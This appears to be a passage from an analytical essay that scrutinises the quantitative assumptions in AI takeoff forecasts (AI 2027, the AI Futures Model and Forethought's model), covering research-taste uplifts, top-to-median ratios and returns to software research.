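| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 0.3 years |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| ASI | 2,000 | – | – |

The uplift rises smoothly between milestones on a logarithmic scale. Nineteen years of human work would take nine months at a constant uplift of 25 and four weeks at 250. If the uplift climbs from 25 to 250, the work takes about three and a half months, which is the 0.3 years given in the forecast.

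The 19 years comes from counting jumps in skill from a median researcher to the best one. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that by the time an AI matches the company's median researcher, the field will have done the equivalent of ten years of research at its 2025 pace, and that humans would need another five to produce a SAR. One jump therefore requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 1.5. The SIAR is two more jumps away, so cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 1.5², from 15 years to almost 34, or about 19 years more.

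That calculation does not use the top-to-median ratio, so raising the ratio alone doesn't make the SIAR any harder to build, even though it makes the SIAR far more productive. That seems wrong, since anyone who thinks the best researchers are further ahead of the median should presumably expect AIs to take longer to catch up with them.

In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland called the human-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. The uplifts are also uncertain, but the forecast's date ranges don't reflect this because the simulation varies the human-only times and keeps the uplifts fixed.

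Other forecasters expected lower uplifts. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch thought humans would need 11.5 years to get from a SAR to a SIAR, less than the forecast's 19, but expected the step to take a year with AI help. Dividing one median by the other is crude, but it gives an average uplift of about 12, compared with more than 60 in the forecast. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Steve Newman's critique *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), also thought the uplifts were too high. He thought the human-only times were somewhat too long as well, and on balance expected a somewhat slower takeoff.

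### The SAR's uplift of 25

To estimate the SAR's uplift, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine changing the company's human workforce one step at a time until it resembles a workforce of SARs.

| Change to the workforce | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast, with the same chips | 7 | 7 |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 | 21 |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | 52.5 |
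| The workers are copies instead of varied people | about 0.5 | 26 |

The first factor is far below 30 because people who work 30 times as fast have only a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own working time. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median respondent expected to work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for frontier researchers, whose work needs more chips, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22% is roughly 7. This contains a small error, because the formula they give for the extrapolation yields 26%, which would make the factor nearly 8. Lifland would raise the factor to about 10 because AIs need no sleep, while Kokotajlo would leave it at 7.

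The factor of 3 for extra workers, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6, comes from brainstorming what the workers could do while chips are scarce. They could stop unpromising experiments early, check designs for confounding variables, and work on theory or other research that needs little compute.

The next step applies the ratio: raising everyone to the best researcher's level multiplies progress by 2.5, with a range of 1.25 to 5. The last step allows for blind spots that copies of one AI would share. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that this multiplies progress by between 0.28 and 0.95, though their summary table puts the lower end at 0.25. The midpoint of either range on a logarithmic scale is about 0.5.

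The last two factors, the gain from matching the best researcher and the penalty for using copies, nearly cancel. Speed and numbers alone give an uplift of 21, and the last two factors together raise it by only about a quarter. Compared with the existing staff at the same speed and in the same numbers, a company of copies would make less progress at the bottom of the diversity range and more than twice as much at the top. The SAR's uplift therefore depends about as heavily on a guess about diversity as on the survey of researchers.

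Kokotajlo and Lifland round 26 to 25, partly because a second calculation gave almost the same answer. It starts with the average overall speedup, about 5, that Forethought's five interviewees expected from 30 faster copies of every employee. About half of AI progress comes from training compute, which grows no faster in this scenario, so software would have to improve nine or ten times as fast to make overall progress five times as fast. They therefore double the speedup, multiply by the same 2.5 for researcher quality, and get 24.

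They found the agreement between the two routes surprising, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Both routes use the 2.5, so an error in it would shift both results in the same direction. The second route also leaves out the first route's discount for lost diversity, although it too ends with a company of copies of the best researcher. The interviewees imagined copies of every employee, so their answers cannot already include that loss. With the discount, the second route would give about 12.

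Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried a third method, multiplying separate guesses about benefits such as better debugging, smaller experiments and better taste. They set aside the result, 417, because it felt too high.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three imaginary companies with equal total compute. The first resembles a future frontier company. The second has a fiftieth of the working time, a fifth of the staff and nobody above the current median. The third has 50 times the working time and 50 times the staff, all of them world-class. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who thinks the second company would be badly handicapped should expect the third to do very well, unless there is some reason why adding labour helps much less than removing it hurts.

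Greenblatt's best guess is that the third company would progress about 20 times as fast as the first. The thought experiment assumes that lost diversity makes little difference, so the figure to compare with 20 is the 52 that the forecast's own factors give on that assumption, not 25. The forecast's AIs are also slower and less numerous than Greenblatt's.

### Testing the square root

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a real company already has half of the gain from all-median to all-best staff. Because the gains multiply, they calculate half of the gain as the square root of the survey's 6.25, which is 2.5. By this estimate, a real company is 2.5 times as productive as an all-median one, and an all-best company is 2.5 times as productive as a real one. They give no data for the halfway point.

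A simple model puts the real company much lower. Assume that researchers' output is lognormal, that the best researcher is at the 99.9th percentile and worth 6.25 times the median, and that a company's output is the average of its members' output. The best researcher is then 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation of log output is

σ = ln(6.25) / 3.09 ≈ 0.59

The mean of a lognormal distribution is e^(σ²/2) times its median, so here the average researcher's output is 1.19 times the median. The best researcher's output is 6.25 times the median, so replacing all the actual staff with researchers as good as the best would multiply total output by 6.25 / 1.19, or about 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, the actual staff's average is only about a tenth of the way from the median researcher to the best.

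Changing the percentile does not help much. If the best researcher is at the 99th percentile, the step is still 4.6. For the average to fall halfway up the gap to the 99.9th percentile, a researcher at that percentile would have to be worth about 14,000 median ones. With a step of 5.2, the SAR's uplift would be about 54 instead of 26.

The weak assumption in this test is that every researcher counts equally in the average, because researchers who get more chips and direct other people's work contribute more than their share of the headcount. The next table keeps the same lognormal population and changes only how the company divides its resources.

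| Share of resources each researcher controls | Actual company relative to all-median | Step from actual to all-best |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Proportional to the researcher's value | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Proportional to the square of that value | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The square root is therefore about right if a researcher who is twice as good controls four times the resources. The best researcher would then control 39 times the resources of the median one, which is a lot but not absurd for someone who runs a large team.

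There is some support for giving the best researchers this much weight. Greenblatt and Lifland note that a few very good researchers may matter a great deal and additional ones less, which would make upgrading the rest of the staff less valuable. One of Forethought's interviewees suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which companies already run despite their organisational problems. If so, a real company already gets much of the benefit of its best people's judgement. A step of 3 or 4 seems easier to defend than 5.2, and 2.5 is at the low end of what this model can produce.

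### Two more jumps to 250, and a looser one to 2,000

Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by the full ratio for each of the two jumps from SAR to SIAR. They no longer take its square root, because every worker in a company of SARs already matches the best researcher. They also switch from a ratio of 6.25 to 3.25, the survey's figure for experiment selection alone, because they think a company with vast numbers of superhuman researchers will have plenty of engineering, so better engineering will add little. Squaring 3.25 gives 10.6, which they round to 10, and multiplying the SAR's uplift of 25 by 10 gives 250. Squaring 6.25 instead would have given an uplift of nearly 1,000.

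The switch is reasonable, but it arguably should come one step earlier. When Kokotajlo and Lifland raise the workforce to the best researcher's level, it is already 30 times faster and 30 times larger, so engineering should already be abundant. Using the square root of 3.25, which is 1.8, in place of 2.5 would lower the SAR's uplift to about 19.

Multiplying by the whole 3.25 each time also assumes that no other part of the research process limits the gain. The usual objection is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI cannot speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research as a whole cannot go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this limit does not apply to better experiment selection, because it multiplies progress even if the company runs and analyses its experiments no faster.

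Newman was not persuaded, and argues in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that AI research also includes collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and much else, and that overall progress is not the product of progress in each. An uplift of 2,000 requires AI to get around almost every obstacle, which Newman calls "pricing to perfection".

Greenblatt answered that a SAR, by definition, does the best researcher's entire job 30 times faster. No part of the job can stay at human speed unless it has to wait for something outside the AI, such as a running experiment. Newman accepted that the argument had rested largely on a misunderstanding of the milestones. Doubts about hard-to-automate tasks are therefore more relevant to how long it takes to build a SAR. Once one exists, the main question is how much more an AI can learn from a fixed supply of chips.

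Newman also objects, more convincingly, that each guess in the forecast rests on the one before, so the result deserves less confidence than any single step. The last step, from 250 to 2,000, is the clearest example. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure it in units of the jump from SAR to SIAR. They allow a bit less than one such jump for extending the AI's lead from one company's researchers to the whole field, and about half a jump for extending its skill to every other cognitive task. The total is about 1.25 jumps, which at a factor of ten per jump would multiply the uplift by 18. They expect diminishing returns, so they reduce the multiplier to 8, which gives 2,000.

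The first part of that estimate conflicts with their guesses about research taste, which put a company's best researcher about 3 times above the company's median researcher but roughly 9 to 30 times above the field's median. If that person is also the best in the field, extending the lead to the whole field takes one to two jumps, rather than the estimated slightly less than one.

The adjustments for diminishing returns are just as loose. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise the 1.25 jumps to 1.5 when they estimate how long humans would take to get from SIAR to ASI, because they expect r, the returns to software research, to increase. But they lower their estimate of the uplift because they expect r to decrease. They presumably meant a falling r both times, since both changes slow the takeoff. Either way, the survey has little influence on the final factor of 8.

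### Room above the best humans

Between SAR and ASI, the uplift grows 80-fold. If better experiment selection accounts for all of that, an ASI must choose experiments about 80 times as well as the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that AIs at the limits of intelligence could exceed this and be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at selecting experiments.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast argues that there is no sign of a sharp drop in returns near the top of the human range, and no reason to think that humans are close to the limits of general intelligence. It also argues that an AI developer can change things that vary little between people, such as brain size and the basic learning algorithm. The second argument is stronger, because the survey the forecast relies on compared only the best researchers with the median, and a single comparison cannot show whether the gains taper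 off towards the top.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast uses Lindy's Law to guess at the upper limit of human research ability. Lindy's Law is a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again, so a pyramid that has stood for millennia will probably stand for millennia more. By analogy, the forecast suggests that the best possible human researcher might be as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above their more typical peers. It describes this reasoning as hand-wavy and highly speculative.

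Lindy's Law works for leaves and pyramids because an observer who arrives at a random moment is unlikely to arrive just before the end. There is no similar reason to think today's best researcher is at a random point between zero ability and the maximum. The analogy also supports only one more gap as large as the one between a company's median and best researchers. That gap is a factor of 3.25, and reaching the forecast's 80 takes nearly four of them multiplied together. The rest of the increase depends on the argument that AI designs can go beyond anything a human brain could do.

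Kokotajlo and Lifland also suggest that among a thousand or a million Earths, someone would have about ten times the research taste of the best person on ours, which is roughly the level of a SIAR. The lognormal distribution they use elsewhere in the forecast does not support this for researchers like those at one company. If each Earth had 1,000 such researchers and the top-to-median ratio were 3.25, the best researcher on a thousand Earths would have 1.9 times the taste of the best on ours. The best on a million Earths would have about 3 times as much, and finding someone with ten times as much would take roughly 30 quadrillion Earths.

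A Pareto distribution with the same ratio has a longer tail and would need only about 200,000 Earths. Drawing on the whole field also helps. With 100,000 researchers per Earth and a ratio of 30, a lognormal distribution reaches about 7 times on a million Earths. The suggestion could be right, but that depends on the shape of the tail, which nobody has measured.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who rewrote drafts of the AI 2027 scenario, recommends Lindy's Law as the default under true ignorance. People who understand the process can do better. Alexander gives the example of air speed, where a good engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at around 3,500 km/h.

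One of Forethought's interviewees argued that noise in experimental data limits how good anyone can get at choosing experiments, and that many humans already do it very well. Another thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, and that abundant AI labour might find more of those few. Both could be right, because a company that ran only the best experiments might progress enormously faster, but even a superhuman researcher can identify them beforehand only as far as their results are predictable.

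## How the AI Futures Model measures research taste in standard deviations

The AI Futures Model calculates the research taste of the latest AI, and the resulting taste of the company as a whole, at every moment of a simulation, whereas AI 2027 gave each milestone a fixed uplift. This requires a scale that runs from ordinary researchers to well past the best human, so the modellers measured taste in standard deviations among researchers at the leading AI project.

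### The human part of the scale

The December 2025 version of the model assumes that human taste is lognormal, with the median researcher at 1 and the 99.9th percentile, 3.09 standard deviations higher, at 3.7. The logarithm of taste therefore has a standard deviation of

σ = ln(3.7) / 3.09 ≈ 0.42

and a researcher who is s standard deviations above the median has a taste of

T(s) = e^(σs) ≈ 1.53^s

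Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.53. A researcher at the 90th percentile has a taste of 1.7, and one who is a standard deviation below the median has a taste of 0.65.

The 1.53 figure is correct only if 3.7 describes the 99.9th percentile. The table shows what 3.7 would imply if the survey respondents were picturing the best of 100 or of 1,000 people instead.

| Who has 3.7 times the median's taste | Standard deviations above the median | Factor per standard deviation | Taste at nine standard deviations |
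|---|---|---|---|
| Typical best of 100 | 2.5 | 1.68 | 110 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.09 | 1.53 | 45 |
| Typical best of 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.50 | 38 |

Confusing the best of 100 researchers with the best of 1,000 or the 99.9th percentile matters a lot, because the error compounds with every further standard deviation. If the respondents were thinking of teams of 100, the model understates how much each standard deviation is worth, and an AI nine standard deviations above the median should have more than twice the taste it has in the model. Confusing the best of 1,000 with the 99.9th percentile hardly changes the result.

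### From effective compute to AI taste

The model places an AI on the same scale according to its effective compute, E:

s = k × log E + c

AI taste = e^(σs)

The slope k sets how fast AIs move up the scale, and the constant c sets where they start. Because s rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, each doubling of effective compute multiplies AI taste by the same factor.

The modellers set the starting point by guessing how much taste an AI will have when it becomes an automated coder. A company whose automated coder has poor taste can run experiments quickly but still needs people to choose them. Kokotajlo checked this guess against intuition. With Kokotajlo's settings for the December version, the AI Futures Project expected AIs to match the median company researcher's taste in about May 2030, around when they made coding ten times as fast. Kokotajlo thought this sounded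 about right.

The slope is harder to interpret because sources give different units for it. Lifland's median estimate was 2.1. In a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forum copy of the December announcement, Thomas Kwa describes the slope as the gain in standard deviations per doubling of effective compute. But at that rate, an AI would go from the median researcher to the 99.9th percentile in one and a half doublings. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum user ronbodkin (2026) gives the unit as standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, which is much more plausible for a value of 2.1.

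A formula in the December announcement provides a check on this. Its median settings imply 0.248 doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute. One standard deviation is 0.61 doublings of taste, so AIs gain about 0.41 standard deviations per doubling of effective compute, or 1.35 per tenfold increase. To gain 2.1 standard deviations in a year, they would need effective compute to grow about 36-fold through a combination of better software and more training compute. That growth is fast, but a slope of 2.1 standard deviations per doubling, or even per tenfold increase, would contradict the formula.

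With a slope of 2.1, AI taste multiplies by 2.4 with each year of progress at the 2025 pace. An AI would need about a year and a half of such progress to go from the median to the 99.9th percentile of researchers, and almost three more years of it to become a SIAR. The calendar time would be shorter if AI had already sped up research.

Raising the top-to-median ratio makes each standard deviation worth more, so AI taste grows faster. As in the AI 2027 forecast, it does not make the milestones harder to reach, because the best researcher stays 3.09 standard deviations above the median. If AIs instead improved their taste by a fixed percentage for each doubling of effective compute, however widely humans differed, raising the ratio from 3.7 to 8 would increase the progress needed to get from the median to the top by about 60%. Measuring taste in standard deviations is reasonable if AIs tend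 to cross the human range in about the same time whether that range is wide or narrow. If wide ranges take longer to cross, anyone who raises the ratio should also lower the slope.

### Where the slope comes from

The AI Futures Project estimated the slope from historical data on how quickly AIs moved through the human range on various other measures. It also assumed that the slope correlates with the speed of coding progress, so simulations with fast coding progress tend to have fast progress in taste too.

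The slope has a large effect on the forecast. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project predicted a slower takeoff than it had in AI 2027, and it thinks that estimating the slope this way caused most of the change in the feedback from better taste. AI 2027 used an estimate of the top-to-median ratio and a separate guess about diminishing returns instead of an explicit slope. Together, these implied that AIs would gain taste quickly.

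Chess shows why crossing times from other fields are hard to apply to research. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), computers played at the level of a human beginner almost as soon as they could play at all, then took about 49 years to surpass the best humans. For most of that time, computers had very little power by today's standards. To get a slope, a modeller has to convert those years into growth in effective compute and decide what effective compute means for a program that mostly searches through possible moves.

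The size of a standard deviation also depends on which people are measured. Chess ratings range from around 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882, but AI companies don't hire beginners. A standard deviation among all chess players therefore represents a much bigger difference in skill than one among professionals selected by a single employer. An AI that improves at a steady rate will pass through the narrower group's standard deviations faster, so a slope measured on a broad population would be too low for researchers at one company. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, attempts a similar conversion, with the caveat that the number of standard deviations gained could depend on the size of the field.

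Research taste may also be a different kind of skill from the ones in the historical data. Another commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that researchers learn taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that it becomes outdated as the research frontier moves away from those experiments. On this view, reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would give an AI a good start but would not keep its taste up to date.

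If this is right, taste depends on the number of recent experiments and on how much an AI learns from each one. In the model, AI taste depends only on effective compute. A company that got most of its gains from better software, with few new chips for experiments, would then improve its AIs' taste more slowly than the model predicts. The model's assumption matters most in a taste-only singularity, where a company would be in roughly this situation. But more capable AIs may also learn more from each experiment, and the commenter agrees that this learning efficiency is central.

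Using a single slope also assumes that all parts of taste improve together. ronbodkin instead divides research into stages. A researcher looks for improvements in small experiments, tries the best one at full scale, and then hopes that the measured improvement makes the model better at things people care about. Predicting whether a small result will hold at scale is a form of taste that AIs can practise, because the large run soon shows whether they were right. It is harder for them to practise judging whether a better score reflects a better model, since the answer may only emerge in use and some apparent gains come from gaming the metric.

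In ronbodkin's main scenario, AIs gain 3 standard deviations per year of 2025-pace progress at the first kind of prediction but only 0.5 at the second, and AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks arrives in February 2029. If AIs gain 3 at both, it arrives in June 2027. ronbodkin assumes the 0.5 without measurements to support it, but the argument that AIs will improve more slowly at the second kind is convincing. Most historical data on AIs crossing the human range come from tasks with clear scores, so they are probably better evidence about the first kind of taste than the second.

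### Averaging taste across the company

An AI's taste and the company's taste are different things while people are still choosing some of the experiments. The model assumes that AIs replace every researcher they surpass and leave the others in place. The company's taste is then the average across all positions, whether a human or an AI fills them. For an AI that is s standard deviations above the human median, the average is

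company taste = e^(σs) × Φ(s) + e^(σ²/2) × Φ(σ − s)

where Φ(s) is the share of researchers below the AI. The first term is the contribution of the AIs in the positions they have taken over, and the second is the contribution of the people who remain.

| Best available AI | AI taste | Share of researchers replaced | Company taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1.09 |
| One standard deviation below the median | 0.65 | 16% | 1.11 |
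| Median researcher | 1 | 50% | 1.23 |
| One standard deviation above | 1.53 | 84% | 1.59 |
| Two standard deviations above | 2.33 | 98% | 2.34 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.7 | 99.9% | 3.70 |

The all-human company's taste starts at 1.09 because the average of a lognormal distribution is above its median. An AI with median taste replaces half of the staff but improves the company's taste by only 12%, because the people it replaces were not much worse than it is and the best half remain. Raising the AI's taste from the median to the 99.9th percentile then triples the company's taste.

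Progress in AI taste therefore has a delayed effect on the company's taste. Making the AI's taste 10% better improves the company's taste by about 4% when the AI is at the median, and by nearly 10% when it is two standard deviations above the median. An outside observer could easily miss this early progress, since AIs might fill half of the research positions before the company's choice of experiments became noticeably better.

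AI 2027 placed a real company halfway between a staff of median researchers and a staff of researchers as good as the best, on a logarithmic scale. The new model places it only about 7% of the way from median to best. In the new model, replacing the whole staff with AIs as good as the best researcher multiplies taste by 3.4. AI 2027's square-root rule would have given 1.9 for the same ratio of best to median taste. So the new model has a lower slope than AI 2027 implied but a larger gain within the human range.

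AI 2027 halved the SAR's uplift to account for copies sharing the same blind spots. The AI Futures Model has no separate discount for this, but the definition of a SAR partly covers the problem. A SAR, using 1% of a company's compute, has to match the taste the company would have if every human researcher were as skilled as the best one. An AI whose copies all made the same mistakes would therefore need to be better in other ways to qualify. The formula makes no such allowance for the weaker AIs that replace part of the staff.

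Kwa doubts that a plain average describes how companies work. The best few researchers set the direction for everyone else, so they probably contribute more to the company's taste than their share of the headcount multiplied by 3.7. In a company of 1,000 people, the formula implies that losing a researcher at the 99.9th percentile would reduce total taste by about a third of 1%, which seems too small for someone who decides what hundreds of colleagues work on.

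The modellers largely agreed. In their reply on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, they said they had intended to replace the mean but ran out of time. A more faithful version would need to track how much experiment compute each human and AI controls, which they thought would be complicated. They added that the model also ignores ways human and AI taste might complement each other.

Giving leaders more weight reduces the gain from replacing the staff, as it did in the test of AI 2027's square root. If each researcher's influence were proportional to their taste, AIs as good as the best researcher would multiply the company's taste by 2.8 instead of 3.4, and an AI with median taste would improve it by only 6%. If influence rose with the square of taste, AIs as good as the best researcher would multiply the company's taste by 2.4.

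The correction disappears once AIs surpass everyone, because the company's taste equals the AI's taste however the model weights the humans. Kwa's objection therefore matters for the period before a SAR and for the size of the jump the SAR brings, but it matters little for how quickly taste grows afterwards.

### Whether nine standard deviations means anything

Kwa also objected to how the model treats AIs far beyond the human range. A SIAR is about nine standard deviations above the median, and in the model its taste is 3.7³, or about 50. Kwa had no idea whether someone that exceptional would have research ideas 50 times as good as the median researcher's.

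Redwood Research illustrates how rare such a person would be by imagining many Earths, each with two million people in the field. Someone six standard deviations above the median would be the best across about 500 Earths, and someone at seven would be the best across about 400,000. By the same calculation, finding someone at nine would take more than 4 trillion Earths. A bell curve assigns a probability to any number of standard deviations, but human brains may not vary enough to produce the people it predicts. Redwood Research estimates that human variability probably runs out somewhere between seven and nine standard deviations, at least without aggressive genetic engineering.

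The modellers replied to Kwa that the model has an upper limit on taste, so AI taste grows more slowly than the exponential formula predicts as it approaches the limit. They consider the exponential a good approximation around the human range. The AI Futures Project also found that limits on intelligence slow takeoff up to superintelligence somewhat, but usually not by much.

The effect of a cap on taste depends heavily on where it is set. Suppose, for illustration, that the uncapped taste T becomes T / (1 + T/M), where M is the highest taste any researcher could have. If M is 500, the cap lowers the 99.9th-percentile researcher's taste by less than 1% and the SIAR's from 51 to 46. If M is 100, the SIAR's taste falls to 34. A cap keeps taste from growing forever, but it answers Kwa's question only if there is an independent reason to choose a particular value of M.

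For the second reply, the modellers used the survey of 12 people to check whether each standard deviation was worth less near the top. They compared taste per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with that between the median and the top. A ratio of 1 would mean no tapering. The median ratio was 1.01 if "top" meant the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if it meant the best of 100.

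The answers support the lognormal curve within the human range, as far as 12 answers can. They are very weak evidence about the next six standard deviations, because a taper too slight to detect in the survey would make a big difference over that distance. If the logarithmic gain from each additional standard deviation were 5% smaller than the one before, and the 99.9th percentile still had a taste of 3.7, the ratio the modellers calculated would be about 0.97, between their two results. But the SIAR would have a taste of 29 instead of 51.

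Each standard deviation could also be worth slightly more than the last. The survey might not detect this either, and the SIAR would then be better than the model predicts. A larger survey could narrow the range of plausible values, but only for human levels of research taste. Finding out what happens beyond the best researchers would require measuring AIs that have already surpassed them.

The project also uses gaps between median and top humans to define its more general milestones, such as AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It estimates how many such gaps above a SAR an AI must be to reach that level, and calls the translation from research skill to general capability very rough. An error in this translation would change how much AIs have to improve to reach the milestone, on top of any error in their speed of improvement caused by the value of a standard deviation.

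### Current values

In August 2026, Lifland raised the median estimate of the ratio from 3.7 to 4 and that of the slope from 2.1 to 2.3. Early results from a test of AI research taste by P-Zero Research had persuaded the modellers that AI taste was improving faster than they had thought. The ratio had stayed at 3.7 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028.

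Brendan Halstead, who contributed a first set of estimates to the August update, chose higher values for both settings, partly because of the same test. Kokotajlo kept his existing values, a ratio of 4 and a slope of 3.

| Median estimates | Ratio | Slope | Factor per standard deviation | Growth in AI taste per year of 2025-pace progress | SIAR's taste before the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August 2026 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.53 | ×2.4 | 51 |
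| Lifland, August 2026 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.57 | ×2.8 | 64 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 4.35 | 2.69 | 1.61 | ×3.6 | 82 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 4 | 3 | 1.57 | ×3.8 | 64 |

The last two columns follow from the model's formulas. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree about human researchers but disagree about how fast AIs improve, so their SIARs are equally good, but Kokotajlo's arrives after less progress. Lifland's change in August came slightly more from the slope than from the ratio. It is also easier to see why a test of AIs would change the slope than the ratio, since the ratio compares two humans. A test that includes people of different abilities could provide evidence about both.

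The November 2026 update, which followed METR's report on Anthropic, did not change these distributions for the ratio and the slope. Lifland and colleagues ran the model with its existing settings and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold by November 2026. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance.

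Selecting such a small share of simulations can change the typical settings even if nobody edits them. It certainly changed the starting level of taste. In the median surviving simulation, AIs already matched the median researcher's taste in September 2026, more than three and a half years before the date in Kokotajlo's December check. The surviving simulations may also have steeper slopes or higher ratios than the full set, so although the input's current median is 4, its median in the runs behind the November forecast may differ.

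The standard-deviation scale shows why that forecast is so short. Suppose an AI matches the median researcher in September 2026 and gains 3 standard deviations per year of 2025-pace progress. If progress runs at twice that pace, the AI would gain 6 standard deviations per calendar year and reach the 99.9th percentile in about six months. The filtered model's median date for a SAR is February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its settings. This extrapolation leaves out further speedups from automation and usually starts from a lower level in September 2026.

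The filtered forecast is slower if the simulations must also match an estimated speedup of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, because AI's contribution then has to have grown more slowly than in most runs that match the November figure alone. Lifland and colleagues considered several changes to the model's settings and structure that might explain why it had not predicted so much acceleration, but they did not reach strong conclusions about which were right.

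## How Davidson, Epoch and later economic models treat researcher quality

The takeoff model that Davidson and Houlden built for Forethought tracks the level of AI software with a single number and has no top-to-median ratio. The number rises when AIs become cheaper to run, faster, or better at research. Gains in quality are counted as parallel-worker equivalents, meaning the number of extra average researchers who would speed up progress by the same amount.

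### Counting better researchers as more researchers

In this model, software doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when the AI gets good enough at research that matching its pace would take twice as many copies of the old version.

Extra copies of a researcher have diminishing returns because they duplicate each other's work and share a fixed supply of chips. In Forethought's middle estimate, n times as many researchers working in parallel make software progress n^0.3 times as fast. Twice as many researchers speed up progress by 23%, and 30 times as many make it 2.8 times as fast. Faster thinking helps more because it doesn't lead to duplicated work, so researchers who think 30 times as fast make progress 5.5 times as fast.

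Inverting the formula converts a ratio of research speeds into a ratio of workforce sizes. If a company of top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as a company of median ones, as the AI 2027 survey suggested, the median company would need about 450 times as many people (6.25^(1/0.3)) to keep up. A speed ratio of about 6 is therefore compatible with Forethought's remark that the best human researcher is worth much more than 30 average ones. Because 6.25 measures the gap in speed and 450 measures it in headcount, putting 450 into a model that takes a ratio of research speeds would produce a far too fast takeoff.

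To illustrate the conversion, Davidson supposes that making researchers one standard deviation more productive helps as much as tripling their number, and that this makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Davidson then assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies the pace by 1.5 again.

| Standard deviations above average | Equivalent number of average researchers | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
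| 1 | 3 | ×1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | ×2.3 |
| 3 | 27 | ×3.4 |
| 6 | 729 | ×11 |
| 9 | about 20,000 | ×38 |

The 1.5 is only an example, though it happens to be close to the AI Futures Model's 1.53 per standard deviation of taste.

Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average people could match a super-genius who makes progress ten times as fast. The last column is still correct if each standard deviation is worth a factor of 1.5, even if 729 average researchers could not replace someone six standard deviations above them.

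The simulation treats a better researcher as a crowd of average ones, and it lets crowds of any size go on speeding up research at the same rate. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but Davidson hopes that the errors roughly cancel. If the simulation gave crowds realistic limits, it would also limit a brilliant AI, even though in reality the limits apply only to crowds. Leaving the limits out avoids this problem, provided that improvements in researcher quality keep helping indefinitely.

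The errors do not cancel for gains that actually come from running more copies. But Davidson expects most progress during takeoff to come from better quality, partly because companies will already have so many copies that more would add little.

### How quality gains raise r

Researcher quality affects the forecast mainly through r, the returns to software research. Forethought starts from Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Training efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so this estimate doesn't count improvements in what AIs can do. Forethought then adjusts the estimate in several steps.

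| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AIs (×2) | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training add further gains (×1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for (×9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse between now and about 2030 (−0.5) | 1.2 |

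The largest upward adjustment is for capability. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an AI with twice the effective compute. Forethought estimates how many doublings of the number of parallel copies would be as useful as this improvement. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought gives more weight to the experiments and settles on 2.

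Each of these figures includes half a doubling because the new AI also needs less compute to run. The other 1.5 doublings, three-quarters of the gain at this step, come from better quality. This supports Davidson's argument that most of the "crowd" in the model is really quality.

Differences between people enter this calculation only through the studies of human productivity, which have less weight than the experiments. Using only the studies' estimate of 2.5 would raise the final r from 1.2 to 1.5, while using only the experiments' 1.7 would lower it to about 1.0, the point at which progress stops accelerating. Forethought allows for errors of this size by drawing r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives roughly a 60% chance that progress speeds up at first.

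Forethought recognises that converting capability into copies is speculative, so it estimates r without that conversion in an appendix. It lowers its initial estimate of 1.4 to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency produces a smaller gain in running efficiency, then raises it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as compressing a trained model. It concludes that r is still fairly likely to be above 1.

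That conclusion looks too optimistic, because the appendix leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which together reduce the main estimate by 70%. The same reduction would turn the appendix's range of 1 to 2 into 0.3 to 0.6, so progress would slow down. In this model, an acceleration at fixed compute probably depends on AIs becoming better researchers, not just cheaper ones.

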